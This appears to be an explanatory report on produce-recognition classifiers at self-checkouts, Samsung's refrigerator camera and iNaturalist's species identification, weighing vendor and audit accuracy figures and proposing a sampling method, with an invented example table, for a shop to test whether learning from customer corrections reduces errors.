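Companies that sell produce recognition report large drops in errors. In *Cracking the Code on Self-Checkout*, Springer (2021) interviewed the founder of KanduAI, which makes software for scales and self-checkouts that gives customers a short list to pick from. He claimed that customers chose the wrong product code about 15% of the time before his company installed the software and 3% afterwards.

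This figure comes from a vendor, and the article doesn't explain how it was measured. It also compares a long menu with a short list, so it doesn't show whether later corrections improved the software. The founder said that the software starts with no knowledge of the shop's products, learns for two to four weeks without showing its answers, and then recognises 90% of items, rising to about 95%. Some of that learning must come from the codes that customers enter, which he said are wrong 15% of the time.

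Diebold Nixdorf's *Vynamic® Smart Vision*, a brochure from March 2026, claims a recognition rate of 93% and customer acceptance of 85%. It describes the software as self-learning, with a database that improves through use. The brochure doesn't define either percentage, so the 93% could mean that the first answer is right or that the right product appears somewhere on the list. It also gives no separate rate for cut or unusual produce.

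Retailers' accounts are more mixed. ECR Group's *Improving the Product Look Up Menu at SCO* summarises a November 2023 meeting about self-checkout (SCO), at which three retailers described their trials. One had put a camera above the scales in its aisles and claimed that the system recognised 99.96% of items. It had also run the system without showing customers the answers, and found that customers chose the wrong product about 4% of the time. Another had tried several versions to find one accurate enough to be useful. The third retailer's system could do little more than spot straight edges, such as those of a wine bottle that a customer weighed as bananas.

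The 4% is the share of cases in which the customer and the system disagreed, so it measures customers' mistakes only if the system was nearly always right. The silent trial is still a good idea, because customers who never see the system's answer can't simply accept it.

Attendees at the meeting also heard that one retailer had sold more carrots than it had bought. Some customers had evidently selected "carrots" when weighing more expensive products. If the retailer's software had learned from their choices, it would have learned to label grapes as carrots. A shop can guard against this by having staff check every correction that lowers the price before the classifier learns from it. It can also compare the weight of each product sold with the weight bought, which requires no photographs.

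Refrigerator owners have no reason to cheat, but they also have little reason to correct anything. In May 2026, Engadget's *Samsung's Bespoke update is big step towards a useful AI* described two weeks with an early version of new software for a refrigerator that photographs food as people put it in. Samsung had added Google's Gemini models, which increased the number of foods the software could recognise from just over 100 to more than 2,000. The reviewer found the improvement profound. The software recognised an obscure Taiwanese shallot sauce, but it also labelled a brightly coloured bandage on his wife's finger as a vegetable, and at times it seemed to guess. Engadget did not measure an error rate, and the improvement came from the Gemini models rather than from owners' corrections.

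### What happened in species identification

The best public data come from iNaturalist, where people post photographs of wild plants and animals and other users confirm or change the species name. A record becomes "Research Grade" when enough users agree. In 2024, iNaturalist ran a series of audits on random samples of its records. It invited users who had made at least three useful identifications of the same kind of organism to identify the organisms in the samples, and compared their answers with the existing names.

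iNaturalist (2024) found 97% of Research Grade records correct in the second audit, and 79% of records that still needed confirmation. The gap doesn't prove that agreement removes errors, since easy species also reach agreement sooner. The third audit covered 10,000 records and took over 2,750 volunteers, according to iNaturalist, and put Research Grade accuracy at 95%. iNaturalist's *Observation Accuracy Experiment v0.4 is Underway* (2024) reports 95% again for the fourth.

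After four audits and 22,000 records, iNaturalist had good estimates of the error rate for many common groups but still had too few records of rare species. In the first audit, the error rate for Asia was 6.25%, which iNaturalist points out was three wrong records. The sample had only 48 records, so the true rate could be from about 2% to 17%.

The volunteers could also see the names others had given, and some had already identified the same record. If people accept wrong names as readily as in the experiments described above, the true accuracy is below 95%.

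These audits measure the accuracy of the community's labels. iNaturalist also trains a classifier on those labels and updates it every month. *Some thoughts on ML accuracy*, published by iNaturalist in March 2024, explains that each version is tested on 1,000 Research Grade records from each of several regions and kinds of organism, using only records that were left out of training. Accuracy was higher for North America and Europe than for South America and Africa, which have fewer photographs. Two versions trained on different selections of photographs differed by less than two percentage points, so a smaller change from one month to the next may not reflect a real improvement or decline. Average accuracy had stayed about the same while iNaturalist added around 1,000 species or other groups to the classifier each month.

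That is a good result for a task that keeps getting harder, but it doesn't isolate the effect of corrections. The test also treats the community's labels as the truth, so when the classifier repeats a community mistake, its answer counts as correct. A staff member explains in the forum thread *Identification Quality On iNaturalist* that the classifier's score can't be compared with the community's, which was measured against experts.

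Lefort and colleagues measured the quality of Pl@ntNet's labels, but not how much a classifier improves by learning from them. None of these companies and projects reports error rates on the same images before and after the system learned from its users. A greengrocer therefore has no published figure for how much a year of corrections reduces errors on sliced or yellow tomatoes, or how many new errors it causes on lemons.

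### Testing a classifier that keeps learning

The shop can produce that figure itself from a random sample of weighings, including those that nobody corrected. For each one, a member of staff records what the item is while holding it. The till hides the classifier's answer so that they can't accept a wrong suggestion.

A purely random sample would contain few unusual items, so staff could instead check one in ten ordinary items and half of the cut or unusually coloured ones, chosen at random within each group. With 1,000 weighings a week, that is 220 checks a week, and after about eight weeks the shop would have at least 370 photographs from each group.

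The shop must score the classifier on these photographs before training on any of them. It should also keep a copy of the classifier from before the corrections and run both versions on the same photographs. Otherwise it can't tell whether the corrections or the season raised the error rate. The table shows an invented result with 370 photographs in each group.

| Group | Wrong before corrections | Errors fixed | New errors | Wrong after corrections |
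|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15 (4%) | 2 | 16 | 29 (8%) |
| Cut | 148 (40%) | 45 | 15 | 118 (32%) |
| Unusual colour | 167 (45%) | 40 | 10 | 137 (37%) |

Because both versions classified the same photographs, only the photographs that one version got right and the other got wrong affect the comparison. The 95% margin of error for the change in the number of errors is roughly twice the square root of the number of those photographs. The corrections removed 30 errors (±15) on cut produce and added 14 (±8) on ordinary produce. Both changes are larger than their margins of error, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

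For the mix of produce in the invented week, the overall error rate rises from 15.4% to 15.6%. A shop that looked only at this figure would conclude that the corrections had made no difference and might switch the learning off. Judging by the separate rates, it would be better to let the classifier keep learning from corrections of cut and unusually coloured produce, and to have staff check corrections of ordinary produce before it learns from them.
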